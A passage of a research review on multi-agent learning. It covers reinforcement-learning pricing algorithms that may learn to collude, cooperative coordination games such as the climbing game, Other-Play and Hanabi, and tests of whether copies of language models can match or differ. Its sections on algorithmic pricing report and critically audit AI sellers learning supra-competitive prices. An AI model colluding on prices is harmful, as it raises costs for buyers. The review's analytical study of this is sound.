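Here r is the change in a firm's best output when its rival produces one more unit, counting only current profit, and d is the additional effect of output on which state comes next. If r is −0.5, for example, the equilibrium becomes unstable when d is below −0.5 or above 1.5. In the simplest design d is zero, so the equilibrium is stable. The switching design can make d large enough to destabilise it. The firms then have some chance of learning to collude if the collusive equilibrium is stable. They might also end up in a cycle.

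Firms choose from a continuous range of quantities in both designs, so the difference comes entirely from what they observe. For someone auditing pricing software, the data the software receives may therefore matter more than whether it picks prices from a list.

Possnig's theorem doesn't apply directly to Frick's sellers, as Frick acknowledges. The theorem assumes a finite number of states, while Frick's sellers respond to any pair of past prices. It also assumes that firms' profit estimates become accurate quickly compared with how fast their strategies change. In Frick's simulations, the actor's learning rate is ten times the critic's.

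### One algorithm with and without a price list

Frick's sellers had a mean profit gain of 30%, compared with 85% for the Q-learning sellers of Calvano and colleagues. The experiments differed in more than the learning method, so this gap does not establish that continuous prices make collusion harder. Frick's sellers did not discount future profits and stopped after a fixed number of rounds, whereas the Q-learning sellers discounted future profits and continued until their strategies stopped changing. The two studies also measured the value of a price cut differently when testing for punishment.

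*Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2024) makes a fairer comparison by testing the same algorithm, PPO, with both kinds of price. One version could choose any price and the other had 15 equally spaced prices. Both used the same hidden layers and learning rate and trained for 200,000 rounds, and each was run 50 times in three markets. In the first market, the cheaper seller takes every customer. The second is similar, but each seller can serve at most 60% of the customers who would buy at a price of zero. The third is the standard logit market. Deng and colleagues called a run competitive if the two sellers charged similar prices and their collusion index was below 0.05.

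| Market | Prices allowed | Competitive runs | Collusion index (price) | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper seller takes all | any | 46% | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Cheaper seller takes all | 15 | 0% | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Limited capacity | any | 0% | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Limited capacity | 15 | 0% | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Standard logit | any | 76% | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Standard logit | 15 | 40% | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Sellers that chose from a price list charged more in all three markets than sellers that could choose any price in a range. Deng and colleagues classify every price-list run in the first two markets as collusive, but the list itself could have produced these prices without collusion.

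In the first market, costs are zero and the lowest price above zero is 1/14, or about 0.071. If both sellers charge it, neither can gain by changing its price in a single round. The collusion index is then 0.14 and the profit gain is 0.27, almost exactly what the sellers that chose from a list of prices achieved.

In the market with limited capacity, zero isn't an equilibrium price under Deng and colleagues' demand rule, though they treat it as the competitive price. If one seller charges zero, it can't serve everyone, so the other can earn 0.04 by selling to some of the remaining customers at 0.2. A seller can secure this profit whatever its rival does, and it already counts as a profit gain of 0.32 on the paper's scale. With 15 prices, both sellers charging 2/14 is an equilibrium of a single round. It gives a collusion index of 0.29 and a profit gain of 0.49, again very close to the reported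 averages.

In the logit market, the two single-round equilibria on the 15-price grid have collusion indices of about −0.01 and 0.07. The threshold of 0.05 lies between them, so a run could count as competitive or collusive depending on which equilibrium it reached. If 40% of runs ended at the lower equilibrium and 60% at the higher, the average index would be 0.04 and the average profit gain 0.06, both close to the reported results.

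The experiment is therefore good evidence that a coarse price list can raise prices, but not that it helps sellers collude. The averages are about what one would expect if PPO sellers learned to play a single-round equilibrium on whatever price list they had, though averages can hide differences between runs.

The study's other algorithms show that letting sellers choose any price in a range doesn't always lead to lower prices. In the logit market, soft actor-critic sellers with continuous prices had a profit gain of about 29%, close to Frick's 30%. Deep Q-network sellers, which use a neural network instead of Q-learning's table, chose from only 15 prices but had a gain of just 7%. Ordinary Q-learning sellers with 15 prices reached about 65%, after ten times as many rounds. A follow-up study, *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*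 (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025), also found that PPO and deep Q-networks generally ended closer to the competitive price than ordinary Q-learning did.

The results for PPO conflict, however. With continuous prices in the logit market, its profit gain was above 80% in Frick's simulations but about −1% in those of Deng and colleagues. The way Deng and colleagues chose their settings may partly explain the difference. They fixed one seller at the competitive price and picked the learning rate and discount factor that brought the other seller to that price fastest. This is a sensible test of whether an algorithm can find a best reply, but it may also favour settings that lead to competitive prices.

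PPO sellers can also learn to respond to their rivals. In *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024), two PPO sellers with limited stock chose from a price list. When the experimenters forced one seller to change its price, both priced competitively for a short time and then returned to high prices. This is closer to punishment than the unconditional high prices in Frick's footnote, though the two markets also differ.

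Some lists contain price changes instead of prices, which can introduce its own bias. Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues (2024), in *By Fair Means or Foul*, let PPO and deep Q-network sellers choose from seven changes, from a large cut to a large rise, and found prices well above the competitive level of 1.01. But the formula they print for converting a change into a new price pushes prices upwards. A seller that charges 1.01 and chooses "no change" would charge 1.32 in the next round, and one that always chose the moderate cut would drift up to about 2.04, well above the monopoly price of 1.50. Schlechtinger and colleagues tried to counteract this by starting each episode at random prices, but if their program follows the printed formula, sellers still couldn't hold a price of 1.01.

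A better test would train three versions of one algorithm with the same settings and number of rounds. The first would output any price, the second would round that output to the nearest of 15 prices, and the third would choose from the same 15 prices without using their order. Comparing the first two would show the effect of the price steps, and comparing the last two would show the effect of knowing which prices are close together. The experimenters should measure each version against the highest single-round equilibrium that its own prices allow, as Bichler and colleagues do, so that they don't mistake rounding for collusion. They could also pair sellers from separate runs, which Frick leaves for future work, to see whether sellers with continuous prices depend as much on their training partners as Q-learning sellers do.

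## Cooperative tasks: discrete and continuous actions, and partners trained apart

Agents that share one reward have no conflict of interest, unlike rival sellers. So when they fail to coordinate, the cause must be how they search for a good combination of choices or what they expect of each other.

### The climbing game

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced the climbing game, in which this search goes wrong. Two agents each pick one of three actions, and both receive the reward for that pair of actions.

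| | Partner picks 1 | Partner picks 2 | Partner picks 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent picks 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| **Agent picks 2** | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.67 |
| **Agent picks 3** | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |

The agents would earn the most, 11, if both picked action 1. But an independent learner sees only its own action and reward. While its partner explores at random, it learns the averages in the last column, so action 3 looks best. The partner's averages, taken down the columns, are −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67, so action 3 looks best to the partner too.

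The agents then improve one step at a time. With the partner on action 3, the first agent finds that action 2 earns 6 instead of 5. The partner then finds that switching to action 2 as well earns 7. The learners that Claus and Boutilier plot followed this path and stayed at 7. An agent that tries action 1 at this point earns −30 unless its partner happens to leave action 2 in the same round. If the partner explores in 10% of rounds by choosing evenly among the three actions, action 1 earns −27.6 on average.

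Researchers call this failure relative overgeneralisation. Agents settle on a worse equilibrium because their actions in it do better, on average, against a partner that might do anything. A short list of actions doesn't prevent this, since it can happen with only three.

Seeing the partner's actions doesn't solve the problem either. Claus and Boutilier also tested joint action learners, which keep a separate value for each pair of actions. Such an agent can learn that the pair (1, 1) gives a reward of 11. But it still rates each of its own actions by averaging these values over its partner's past actions, so it performs much like an independent learner. Claus and Boutilier argue that, if exploration fades in a suitable way, both kinds of learner almost surely reach an equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one.

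An optimistic agent could instead rate each action by the highest reward it might bring. In the climbing game, the ratings would be 11, 7 and 5 for one agent and 11, 7 and 6 for the other, so both would pick action 1. Claus and Boutilier tried optimism in a different game, where the agents earn 10 if both pick action 1 or both pick action 3, and lose 10 if one picks 1 and the other picks 3. Both picking action 2 earns 2, and the remaining pairs earn nothing. Purely optimistic agents did badly because actions 1 and 3 look equally promising and an agent can't tell which one its partner will choose. When the agents also considered how likely the partner was to match them, they reached one of the two best outcomes every time.

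Optimism thus keeps agents from avoiding actions for fear of a bad partner, but it doesn't solve the matching problem. It can also mislead agents when rewards are random, since a single lucky round can make a poor action look good.

### A narrow peak in a continuous range

Relative overgeneralisation also affects agents with continuous actions. Wei, Wicke and colleagues (2018), in *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning*, study a game called Max of Two Quadratics, in which two agents each choose a number and share the reward

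max{ −0.8 × [(a₁ + 5)² + (a₂ + 5)²] / 9, 10 − (a₁ − 5)² − (a₂ − 5)² }.

The first expression is a broad hill whose top, at (−5, −5), pays 0. The second is a narrow hill whose top, at (5, 5), pays 10. (The coordinates as printed in the paper would put both tops in the same place, so this version puts the high one opposite the low one that Wei and colleagues describe.)

A gradient learner changes its action in whichever direction seems to raise the reward. Suppose both agents start near 0. With the partner at 0, the first agent earns most at −5 and can't reach the narrow hill with any action, because that requires the partner's action to be above about 0.3. Each agent therefore moves down towards −5, which puts the narrow hill further out of the other's reach. If actions can range from −10 to 10, following the gradient leads to the lower hilltop from about 79% of all starting pairs.

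Wei and colleagues compared two methods on this game, running each 50 times. One was MADDPG, an actor-critic method in which a shared critic receives both agents' actions during training. It never reached the higher peak. Although its critic can evaluate pairs of actions, MADDPG updates each agent using actions that the partner took in earlier rounds, so the agent is again averaging over a poor partner.

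The other method, multiagent soft Q-learning, reached the higher top in 72% of runs. Each agent learns to propose a pair of actions and then carries out its own half. It proposes each pair with a probability proportional to exp(value/α), where α starts high and then falls. Wei and colleagues divided the rewards by ten, so the two tops differed by 1. At α = 1, an agent is only 2.7 times as likely to propose the higher top as the lower one, so it keeps exploring widely. At α = 0.1, it is about 22,000 times as likely. The agents can find the narrow hill because they search broadly before settling down.

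This result is good evidence that the search method matters, but the agents are not independent learners, because their shared critic trains on both agents' actions. *CURO* (2022) adds that Wei and colleagues tested the method only in games with a single state, and that the number of joint actions it must model grows exponentially with the number of agents. A later method in *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives each agent its own value estimates. Each agent predicts a range of possible next states and uses samples from that range to set its learning target. When actions are continuous, it also trains an actor to choose them.

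### When a list of actions helps

A discrete list of actions lets a learner compare distant options directly, without passing through the low-reward actions between them. Suppose the agents in Max of Two Quadratics must choose whole numbers from −10 to 10, and each at first faces a partner that picks among them uniformly at random. The number 4 has the highest average reward, −4.0, compared with −5.5 for −5. Once both agents choose 4, they are on the narrow hill and can climb to its peak. So in this game, local search does more harm than averaging over a random partner.

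A shorter list of actions can bring back the averaging problem. If the agents can choose only −10, −5, 0, 5 or 10, the average reward is −7.2 for choosing 5 and −6.7 for choosing −5, so both agents start on the broad hill.

Limiting agents to a list of actions also makes them less precise. If the top of the higher hill were at (5.5, 5.5), agents restricted to whole numbers would lose 0.5 of the 10 points available. If that hill were also a tenth as wide, the loss would be 50 points, more than the 10 available, and they would miss the hill altogether.

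Even so, very coarse lists of actions work surprisingly well in some control tasks. *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (2026) describes earlier work in which each part of a robot's action could take only its lowest or highest value. This did about as well as leading continuous methods on standard benchmarks. The method treats each part of the action as a cooperating agent, but one program trains all the parts together, so the result isn't evidence about agents that learn separately.

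Restricting an agent to extreme actions works best if it can switch between them quickly. *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (2026) describes a task in which particles push boulders to landmarks. A particle can move in any direction in the continuous version, while in the discrete version it chooses among eight directions and standing still. To travel along a line between two of the eight directions, a particle in the discrete version has to zigzag. Short moves keep its path close to the line, so precise continuous actions become more valuable when the particle gets fewer, longer moves.

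The number of joint actions is a separate problem. Two agents with 21 options each have 441 joint actions, but six such agents have about 86 million. A program that trains the team can use value decomposition, which calculates the team's value from separate values for each agent, so that it stores only 126 values for the six agents instead of one for each joint action.

Decomposing the team's value can make it inaccurate, as the climbing game shows. The simplest decomposition adds one number for each agent's action. If the program fits these numbers to all nine rewards equally, it values the pair (1, 1) at −9.2 when the actual reward is 11, and the safe pair (3, 3) at 8.8 when the actual reward is 5. A sum of separate numbers cannot show that action 1 is excellent with one choice by the partner and terrible with another. *PairVDN* (Buzzard, 2025) therefore decomposes the team's value into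 functions of pairs of agents. This improved results in Box Jump, a new cooperative task for many agents, though finding the best joint action takes more computation.

Agents with continuous actions often have the opposite problem, because their policies can represent too few alternatives. A standard actor draws its action from a bell curve, which has a single peak. If moving left or right is good but going straight causes a crash, a curve wide enough to cover both good options is centred on the bad one. *Diffusing to Coordinate* (2026) replaces the bell curve with a diffusion model, which refines random noise step by step into an action and can represent several peaks. This can help agents explore, but it doesn't make them choose the same peak. The paper also trains the agents together using shared information, which can help them do so.

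Continuous actions also make it harder to work out how much each agent contributed to a shared reward. One approach compares the team's reward with what it would have received if that agent had taken a default action. According to *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026), such comparisons have worked well with discrete actions but poorly in continuous tasks where a slight change of action can alter the outcome. The paper proposes drawing the default from the agent's past actions, so that it gradually moves towards the agent's usual behaviour.

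A list of discrete actions is most useful when good outcomes are far apart and the agents can either tolerate some error or correct it by acting often. It is a poor choice when success depends on fine adjustments. Almost all the evidence for both claims comes from agents that trained together.

### The odd lever

Agents trained together can learn to coordinate with each other but fail to coordinate with partners trained separately. In one of the simplest games that Claus and Boutilier tested, two independent learners had two actions each and earned 10 for matching. They learned to match within about 50 rounds, settling on one action in about half of the trials and the other action in the rest. Two agents from different trials would therefore match only about half the time, even though each had learned to match its original partner.

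*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game with ten levers to show how agents might avoid this. Two agents trained separately each pull one lever, and they earn its reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. The agents have no shared names for the levers, so an agent that chooses one of the nine can at best expect its partner to pick among those nine at random, which gives an expected reward of 1/9, or about 0.11. If both agents choose the tenth lever, they earn 0.9 for certain. The tenth lever would still be the better choice with any reward above 1/9.

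The lever stands out because of its payoff, but it works much like a focal point, since the agents choose it for being unique even though it pays less than the others. Choosing it is dependable only if both agents reason this way. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that an agent expecting a partner trained in the usual way would do better to pick at random among the other nine levers.

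The usual way is self-play, in which a program controls both players during training. Suppose it starts by pulling each lever about 10% of the time, but by chance pulls the fourth slightly more often. That lever then produces more matches than the others, so training makes the program choose it even more often, until it pulls nothing else. Another run, starting from different random numbers, may settle on the seventh lever. Both programs get a reward of 1 when playing with their own copies, so nothing in training corrects the arbitrary choice. Self-play trains for the highest reward, so the program learns to avoid the odd lever.

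Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, changes the training objective. It looks for the policy π with the highest average reward when the partner follows the same policy under a random relabelling φ:

average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where J is the expected reward. The relabellings swap only things that are interchangeable in the game, such as the nine equal levers. A program that always pulls the fourth lever now meets a partner that pulls any of the nine with equal probability, so it matches once in nine rounds. The odd lever has no equivalent to be swapped with, so the program learns to pull it. In 30 runs, agents trained with Other-Play coordinated on the odd lever both in training and with agents from other runs.

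Hu and colleagues then tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and give each other a limited number of hints about which cards to play. The colours are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffles them. For each training method, Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with different random seeds and four network designs.

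| Training method | Score with training partner | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Self-play agents scored almost perfectly with their own partners but very poorly with partners trained separately. One agent used a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while another read the same hint as "play your second card". Pricing agents similarly lose most of their profits when rematched with agents they didn't train with.

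In the extra task, the agent had to predict whether each of its cards was playable, and this helped more than Other-Play did. Hu and colleagues suggest that the task makes agents rely on the facts of the game instead of private codes. Other-Play doesn't rule out all such codes. For example, one agent used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are shuffled.

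Twenty members of a board game club also played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with an earlier self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents trained the same way from different random seeds, so playing well with them didn't prepare it to play with people. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) makes such tests easier to repeat by providing Hanabi partners trained on more than 100,000 games played by people.

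### Ties that symmetry leaves open

Other-Play works in the lever game because only one policy is best under relabelling. Treutlein and colleagues show that adding a second round can create more than one best policy, so Other-Play can fail. In their game, two agents pull one of two levers in each of two rounds, seeing each other's first choice before the second round. They earn 1 for each match and lose 1 for each mismatch.

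The agents can only choose at random in the first round. If they match by luck, they can match again by both repeating their choice or by both switching. If they mismatch, they choose at random again. Two agents that both repeat after a match earn 0.5 on average over the two rounds, and so do two that both switch. If one repeats and the other switches, they lose 0.5 on average. Other-Play rates the two policies equally, and it learned one in some runs and the other in others.

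Repeating seems natural to most people, but the training objective doesn't favour it. Treutlein and colleagues therefore add a tie-breaking rule. Each developer trains several policies, scores them with a neural network that the developers have agreed on beforehand, and keeps the highest-scoring one. The network's weights are random, so the scores have no meaning, but developers who use the same network tend to pick compatible policies. With up to 32 policies to choose from, agents from separate runs came close to the best possible average.

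Treutlein and colleagues prove that Other-Play with suitable tie-breaking is optimal when developers can agree on an algorithm but not on labels. They also raise the main objection, which is that developers who agree on an arbitrary tie-breaking rule have settled on a convention in advance, and the problem was meant to exclude that. They suggest that developers should share only general ideas for an algorithm, not code, settings or random numbers, but they accept that the line between an idea and a detail is vague.

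A recent test suggests that agents trained with Other-Play can still coordinate when some details of their implementation differ. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, varied features such as the network design and learning rate schedule to produce 22 versions of the method, and trained eight agents with each on Yokai, a cooperative card game. They discarded 11 versions whose agents played poorly even with their own partners. Among the rest, agents from different versions scored an average of 4.85 together, compared with 4.89 for agents from the same version.

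The comparison is reassuring about these details but less so about independent developers, because one team made all the versions by varying one training method. Developers who wrote the software from scratch might also interpret the method differently, for example in deciding which parts of a game are interchangeable.

### Actions that resemble what they refer to

Other-Play tries to make agents ignore labels, but people often use them. For example, a customer who doesn't speak the shopkeeper's language might hold up one finger to ask for one basket. In *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied whether agents could learn to use this kind of resemblance between a signal and its meaning without seeing any human play.

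In their game, two players each hold five cards, and each card has a number from 1 to 3 and a letter from A to C. Both players can see all the cards, but only the hinter knows which of the guesser's cards is the target. The hinter shows one of its own cards, and the guesser picks the card it thinks is the target. For example, a hinter that holds a copy of the target can show that copy.

Ordinary networks learned private codes. They succeeded about 85% of the time with their training partners but only 27% with others, compared with 28% for random play. These networks received the cards as input but treated their possible actions as unlabelled outputs. Ma and colleagues then gave a network the features of each possible action as input too, so that it could compare the card it might choose with the cards on the table.

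Agents with this design learned one of two conventions, matching either cards that were as similar as possible or cards that were as different as possible. Agents from separate runs succeeded 77% of the time when both used similarity and 71% when both used difference, but almost never when they used opposite rules. The overall success rate in cross-play was 37%, about what would be expected if the agents were evenly divided between the two rules.

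People used similarity. Ten students succeeded 75% of the time when guessing from each other's hints, and agents that had learned the similarity rule succeeded 77% of the time with the students' hints. The human convention can therefore arise without human data. But Ma and colleagues identified the agents that used similarity before testing them with people. A developer who trained a single agent would have about an even chance of getting one that did the opposite of what people expect.

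The same study shows that the order of the options can matter. In another version of the task, each card had only a number from 0 to 19. When the network received each number as a separate label, with no information about which numbers were close, the agents formed no common conventions and succeeded 36% of the time in cross-play. When the encoding reflected the distance between numbers, two conventions appeared again. Some agents ranked both hands in the same order, so with hands of 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 they paired 1 with 2, 2 with 3 and 3 with 4. Others reversed one of the hands. Agents succeeded more than 90% of the time with separately trained partners who used the same convention. The options were the same in both cases, so the improvement came from encoding how they were related.

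### Policies written by language models

The newest cross-play results come from programs written by language models. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave language models the rules of a game and asked for a program that would coordinate well with independently written partners. Each model could test its program against a copy of itself and revise it, but it couldn't see programs from other runs. They used Yokai and Overcooked V2, a game in which two agents prepare and deliver meals together. The Overcooked figures below are averages over six kitchen layouts, and the Yokai figures are for the version with nine cards and perfect memory.

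| Source of the agents | Overcooked, own partner | Overcooked, cross-play | Yokai, own partner | Yokai, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 171 | −17 | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Other-Play | 142 | 15 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The models' programs did almost as well with unfamiliar partners as with copies of themselves. Some of the kitchens require agents to settle on a convention during the game, which earlier methods could not do. Chirra and colleagues found that some programs took on complementary roles or predicted how their partner would respond.

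These scores don't show why the programs were compatible. The partners came from separate runs, but the same language model wrote both programs, so they may share its habits as well as its skill. Chirra and colleagues report that programs written by different model families were also compatible, which makes a single model's habits a less likely explanation. Different models may still have learned similar habits from similar text. The models might also have seen these games in training, but GPT-6 Astra couldn't correctly name any of the six kitchen layouts when Chirra and colleagues asked it to.

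The language models were also told that their programs would work with strangers, whereas self-play rewards a program only for its success with its own partner. Earlier work found that language models wrote poor programs for working with strangers, even in simple tasks. That work used older models and gave them only one attempt, so the improvement could come from better models, testing and revision, or both.

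In Hanabi, language models did less well without help from conventional training. Chirra and colleagues gave them a written description of human players' conventions. When paired with a bot that follows those conventions, the resulting programs played better than earlier methods, but the best existing agents still scored higher with partners from their own method. Combining the programs with self-play brought the scores to about the same level. Because the conventions came from the instructions, the experiment tested how well the programs followed an agreement, not whether they could coordinate tacitly.

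### One policy for different roles

Identical players easily choose the same action but struggle to take different roles. This matters even during training, because developers often use a single network for every agent in a team. This practice, called parameter sharing, leaves fewer parameters to train and lets every agent's experience improve the same network. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces it to work from 1993.

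Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show what it can cost in coordinated divergence, when two agents must pick different actions from a list of two. If both follow one policy that picks the first action with probability α and gives them no way to tell themselves apart, they succeed with probability

2α(1 − α),

which is never more than 0.5. Agents with separate policies can succeed every time, one by always picking the first action and the other by always picking the second. The loss grows with the size of the team. If four agents must choose four different actions, a shared policy succeeds at most 9.4% of the time.

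Fu and colleagues found the same problem in a task where two agents start at opposite ends of a narrow bridge and one must step aside to let the other pass. Agents with a shared policy scored −0.64, while agents with separate policies reached the best possible score of −0.48, as did agents that shared a network but received an identifying number as part of their input. With that number, the network can learn that agent 1 should cross and agent 2 should wait, so the agents don't need separate networks to take different roles.

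In larger tasks, separate networks can perform worse than a shared one. Fu and colleagues trained teams to fight in the video game StarCraft, and these were the teams' win rates on three of the ten maps they tested.

| Map | Shared network with agent numbers | Shared network without numbers | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 89% | 35% | 44% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 88% | 80% | 11% |
| MMM2 | 91% | 92% | 13% |

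Separate networks have more parameters in total, and each learns from fewer examples, which probably explains why they did badly on maps with many agents. Giving each agent an identifying number helped a great deal on the first map but made no real difference on MMM2. Units in StarCraft see different parts of the battle, so they can often act differently even if they share a policy and have no identifying numbers.

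Fu and colleagues also let agents choose in turn, each seeing what the others had just chosen, so that a single policy could learn all the ways of dividing up the actions instead of only one. Agents that can't communicate can't use this method.

Numbering the agents is also a form of prior agreement. Within a team, the developer can make one agent number 1 and the other number 2. No one does this for two agents from different teams that meet on the bridge. If both have learned to cross first, they will block each other, however well each played with its own partner.

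## Language models answering coordination questions

Unlike Q-learning sellers, language models can read the names of their options, and two copies of one model have the same tendencies when answering a question, even though they have never played together. This should make it easy for copies to choose the same answer and hard for them to choose different ones. Ballestero and colleagues tested both predictions.

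### Picking, matching and differing

Sixteen language models and 301 people in the United States answered 12 open questions that asked for things such as a city, a colour, a month or a positive number. One group of people could give any valid answer. A second group could earn an extra dollar by giving the same answer as a partner, and a third by giving a different one. The models got equivalent instructions, but no money. Each model answered every question 50 times in each condition. These were the average agreement rates.

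| | Free choice | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

People and models agreed more often when matching was rewarded and less often when differing was rewarded. In all three conditions, every model agreed with its own copies more often than people agreed with each other.

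Fifty answers from one model are more like fifty answers from one person who forgets each previous answer than answers from fifty people, so pairs of different models are fairer to compare with people than pairs of copies are. Pairs of different models still matched much more often than people did, and they were only slightly worse at differing, succeeding 92% of the time compared with 96% for people. Most of the models' difficulty with differing therefore comes from being paired with a copy.

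The instructions also told models to "think thoroughly" when trying to match or differ, but not when choosing freely. When Ballestero and colleagues added this phrase to the free-choice instructions for 14 of the models, agreement between copies fell from 57% to 45%. The main figures therefore understate how much the models changed their answers to match, and overstate how much they changed them to differ.

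The averages hide large differences between models. Here are the agreement rates between copies for five of them.

| Model | Free choice | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 89% | 79% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 85% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65% | 75% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 8B | 28% | 40% | 12% |

Gemma 3 27B gave nearly the same answers whatever the goal. Even when it was supposed to differ from its partner, it averaged fewer than two distinct answers per question over 50 attempts. Claude 4 Sonnet and two other models matched less often when they were trying to match than when they chose freely. This may be because a strong habit gives every copy the same answer, while reasoning about the partner can lead copies to different conclusions.

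### More than habit

Models' most common answers about numbers changed when matching was rewarded, which shows that they don't match only out of habit. When models chose freely, 37% of their answers were 7, 33% were 42, and only 5.8% were 1. When they were trying to match, 78.8% were 1, which is easier to justify as the unique choice than 7 or 42.

The letter E rose in the same way, from 8% of the models' free choices to 50% of their answers when matching was rewarded. E is the most common letter in English text, but A is the first letter of the alphabet, and 46% of the models' answers were A. An option can stand out for a good reason and still fail as a focal point if another stands out for an equally good reason. Two answers drawn at random from all the models' answers would match about 46% of the time, compared with about 54% for people, who mostly chose A.

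When asked to name a month, 36% of people trying to match chose November, compared with 11% of those choosing freely. The experiment took place on 24 November, so people could use the date as a shared clue. The models had no such clue in their instructions, and about half of their answers were January.

Ballestero and colleagues also used another language model to classify the reasoning the models wrote before answering. When trying to match, the models mostly wrote about what their partner would find obvious or looked for a rule that singled out one answer. When trying to differ, they mostly wrote about choosing something obscure. The share of texts with the appropriate strategic reasoning rose by 68 percentage points in both cases, but agreement between copies changed by only 14 points for matching and 31 for differing.

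### Why copies fail to differ

The models sensibly reasoned that they should avoid the obvious answer when trying to differ, but two copies that avoid it in the same way end up at the same less obvious one. September wasn't among the models' five most common months when they chose freely, but it made up 30% of their answers when they were trying to differ. As the theory of identical players implies, copies need either a difference between them or a reliable way to choose at random.

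A shortage of possible answers can't explain why copies of a model failed to give different answers. Most models could list close to 100 valid answers to most of the questions. Ballestero and colleagues had the models write such a list and then choose from it at random. Agreement between copies fell to 12%, from 26% in the original condition, where the same models reasoned about how to differ. Truly random choice from lists of this size would give about 2% on average, even counting the questions about letters and months, which have fewer possible answers.

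Copies did even better when one chose from a list and the other answered in the usual way. They agreed only 4% of the time, the same rate as people. Part of the benefit comes from the two copies following different procedures, so even an imperfect random choice can be enough.

Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, also helped copies differ but made them worse at matching. Lowering it had the opposite effects. Even at the most extreme settings the ten models in this test allowed, people were still better than the models at differing and worse at matching.

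Giving the models personas was another way to make them less alike. Ballestero and colleagues described 50 of the human participants to the models by age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education, and had the models answer as those people. This brought agreement between copies of the same model closer to the human rates, but people were still better at differing. Among pairs of different models, the personas didn't help them differ and made them worse at matching.

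Information about the partner made little difference. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy raised agreement by 1.7 percentage points when the aim was to match and lowered it by 2.0 points when the aim was to differ. The models' written reasoning changed more. They discussed random choice more when trying to differ from a copy, but knowing that it would help was evidently not enough to make them choose randomly.

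When copies of a model can see the results of earlier rounds, they can repeat the same mistake. In *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), two copies had ten rounds to collect eight balls, and neither got a ball if both reached for it. At temperature zero, they never collected all eight in time. After each collision, both revised their choice in the same way and reached for the same ball again. Calling one copy Leader and the other Follower didn't help, because the names didn't assign particular balls to either copy.

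Predicting the partner's choice didn't solve the problem either. Yuan and colleagues found that copies of a model predicted each other's targets with more than 90% accuracy when both had to choose the same ball, but only about 30% when they had to choose different ones. If a model predicts that its copy will take the red ball and so takes the blue one, the copy may reason the same way and take the blue ball too.

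The copies coordinated well when a prompt made each one decide whether a target needed one agent or both, and then use its role to work out its share. This raised the success rate across all versions of the task to 99.6%, compared with 71.1% for copies that predicted each other. The prompt gives both copies the same procedure for dividing the work, so it is partly an agreement made in advance, like the agent numbers that help a shared policy take on different roles.

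Similar problems arise in larger groups. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) studies a version of the El Farol problem, in which many agents decide separately whether to use something with limited capacity and do badly if too many choose it. The paper reports that language models coordinated no better than people or simple programs.

### Favourite numbers

Asking a model the same question 50 times gives only a rough estimate of how likely it is to give each answer. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) instead calculated the probability that a model gives each number when asked for a random integer from 1 to N. The study covered 18 families of small models whose internal probabilities can be inspected. Most families had both a base version, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, also trained to follow instructions.

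In all 15 pairs Ansari could compare, the tuned version was less random than the base version. The table covers 33 combinations of a tuned model and a prompt format. In the last column, 0 means every number is equally likely and 1 means the model always gives the same number.

| Range | Most common favourite | Combinations with that favourite | Median concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 91% | 0.85 |
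| 1 to 10 | 7 | 85% | 0.82 |
| 1 to 20 | 14 | 36% | 0.74 |
| 1 to 30 | 17 | 42% | 0.76 |
| 1 to 100 | 42 | 39% | 0.85 |

A longer list didn't make individual models much more random, but it made them less likely to share a favourite. Two of the 33 combinations drawn at random have the same favourite about 83% of the time when the range is 1 to 5, and 21% of the time when it is 1 to 20. The length of the list may therefore affect coordination between different models much more than coordination between copies of one model.

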